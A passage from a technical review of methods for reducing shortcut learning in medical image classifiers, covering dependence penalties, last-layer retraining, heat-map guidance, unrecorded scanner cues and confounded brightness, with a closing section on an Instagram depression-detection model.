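Distance correlation alone barely helped on X-rays, and maximum mean discrepancy did worse than ordinary training when there was no link. One likely reason is that two parts cannot be independent if each predicts its own label well and the two labels agree in 95% of images. The penalty on dependence then works against accuracy until rebalancing breaks the link between the labels. This doesn't explain why mutual information worked without rebalancing.

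The methods also helped little when the link was weaker. On the handwritten digits, none helped substantially unless the two labels agreed in more than 85% of images. The benchmark covered one shortcut at a time, but *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) reports that reducing mutual information can mitigate several at once in MRI scans and X-rays.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the real signs of disease. If so, changing how its last layer weighs them might be enough to remove the reliance. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) proposed freezing the rest of the network and retraining that layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not hold.

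Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on the skin images with coloured patches. They pasted patches into some of the malignant images, then retrained the last layer on 240 images, split equally among benign and malignant lesions with and without patches.

| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
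|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 96% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65% | 99% |

The network detected many more cancers after retraining, but much of the gain may come from a lower effective cut-off. On images without patches, sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points and specificity fell by 17, so Youden's J rose only from 0.59 to 0.64. The original training data had over seven benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining set had equal numbers. This change in balance would make the model more likely to predict cancer.

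Retraining the last layer did not make the network ignore patches either. Before retraining, pasting in a patch hardly affected how well the network detected cancers, unlike in the network that Nauta and colleagues tested. Afterwards, the network found 99% of cancers with a patch and 86% of those without. Only malignant images had pasted patches, so the new layer may have learned to treat traces of the editing as a sign of cancer. Le and colleagues also found units in the network that responded to both lesions and patches, and a new last layer cannot separate these two responses.

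*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced the last layer of chest X-ray networks with a set of decision trees. Combined with methods such as reweighting, this gave better and fairer results than retraining the whole network, with much less computation.

### Directing the model to the lungs or the lesion

Some researchers penalise a model whose heat map does not match the anatomy. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained a second network to distinguish heat maps from outlines of the lungs. The diagnostic model then had to produce heat maps that the second network classified as outlines. Its F1 rose significantly (p = 0.012). But the test has the same flaws as the test in their study of brightness, texture and shape, described earlier, so the higher score is not evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts.

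In that study, Batchuluun and colleagues used a simpler attention penalty, which applies only when most of the heat map lies outside the lungs. In DenseNet-121, an average of 90% of the heat map was already inside the lungs before they added the penalty, and 94% was inside afterwards, so the penalty probably affected few images. Neither method can remove a brightness cue, because exposure changes the lungs as well as the background.

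Bai and colleagues trained a transformer to outline lesions as well as classify images. They checked how often the patch most similar to the network's overall summary lay within a box around the lesion. The figure rose from 7% to 13% for breast ultrasound and from 4% to 12% for collapsed lungs, but fell from 39% to 27% for skin lesions, even though accuracy on the skin images rose from 83% to 86%. Training the network to match images with medical descriptions raised the figure to 39% for ultrasound and 77% for skin images, but only to 8% for collapsed lungs.

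A model whose heat maps focus more closely on the relevant anatomy doesn't necessarily perform better on new data. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) tested several ways of making networks use the relevant anatomy to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sites. Training on masked images improved results on new data without moving the heat maps closer to the anatomy. Another method improved the heat maps but didn't meaningfully improve results on new data when site and diagnosis were unrelated.

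### Unknown cues and missing records

Reweighting, adversarial training and disentanglement need a label for the cue on all or many of the training images. If nobody recorded the scanner, developers can train one model, assume that the images it gets wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, and give those images more weight when training a second. But those images may just be difficult or mislabelled. Le and colleagues note that methods without cue labels improve worst-group accuracy but perform worse than methods that have them.

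Reporting rules could make such records more common. Authors who follow CLAIM, a checklist for research on AI in medical imaging, should describe where their data came from and how they processed the images. Müller and Berens point to the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidance and US oversight of medical devices, all of which stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to address the origin of their data and examine it for biases that could affect people's health, but this duty does not apply yet. The article does not specifically mention scanners or image brightness.

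Removing one cue may also lead a model to use another. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of their training images, networks relied on size instead. X-rays contain many cues to the hospital they came from. Compton and colleagues' networks could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 × 8 pixels. Equalising brightness or cropping out the margins would probably leave enough other cues to identify the source.

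### When colour or brightness is also a sign

Suppose pneumonia raises the average brightness of an X-ray by one standard deviation and a hospital's new scanner raises it by another. If all the ill patients went through the new scanner and all the healthy people through the old one, brightness would have an AUC of 0.92. At a hospital that assigns patients to the two scanners at random, the AUC would be 0.74. Removing all brightness differences there would reduce it to 0.50, while removing only the scanner's effect would raise it to 0.76.

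Developers cannot tell from the training data how large the scanner's effect is, because all the healthy people were scanned on the old scanner and all the ill patients on the new one. No training method can recover the missing information. Developers would need images of similar people, or of the same test object, from both scanners.

### Taking colour out of the Instagram model

Without colour, Reece and Danforth's depression model would use only a rough count of faces from the photos themselves. It would also keep likes, comments, posting frequency and whether the user had applied a filter. Any remaining accuracy would come mostly from how people used the app, and filter use would still give some information about colour.

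Normalising the photos would remove the differences in colour and brightness. That would help if the differences came from phones or fashions, but it would discard the signal if depressed people choose greyer pictures. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Reweighting by gender is also impossible, because the survey did not ask depressed participants their gender.
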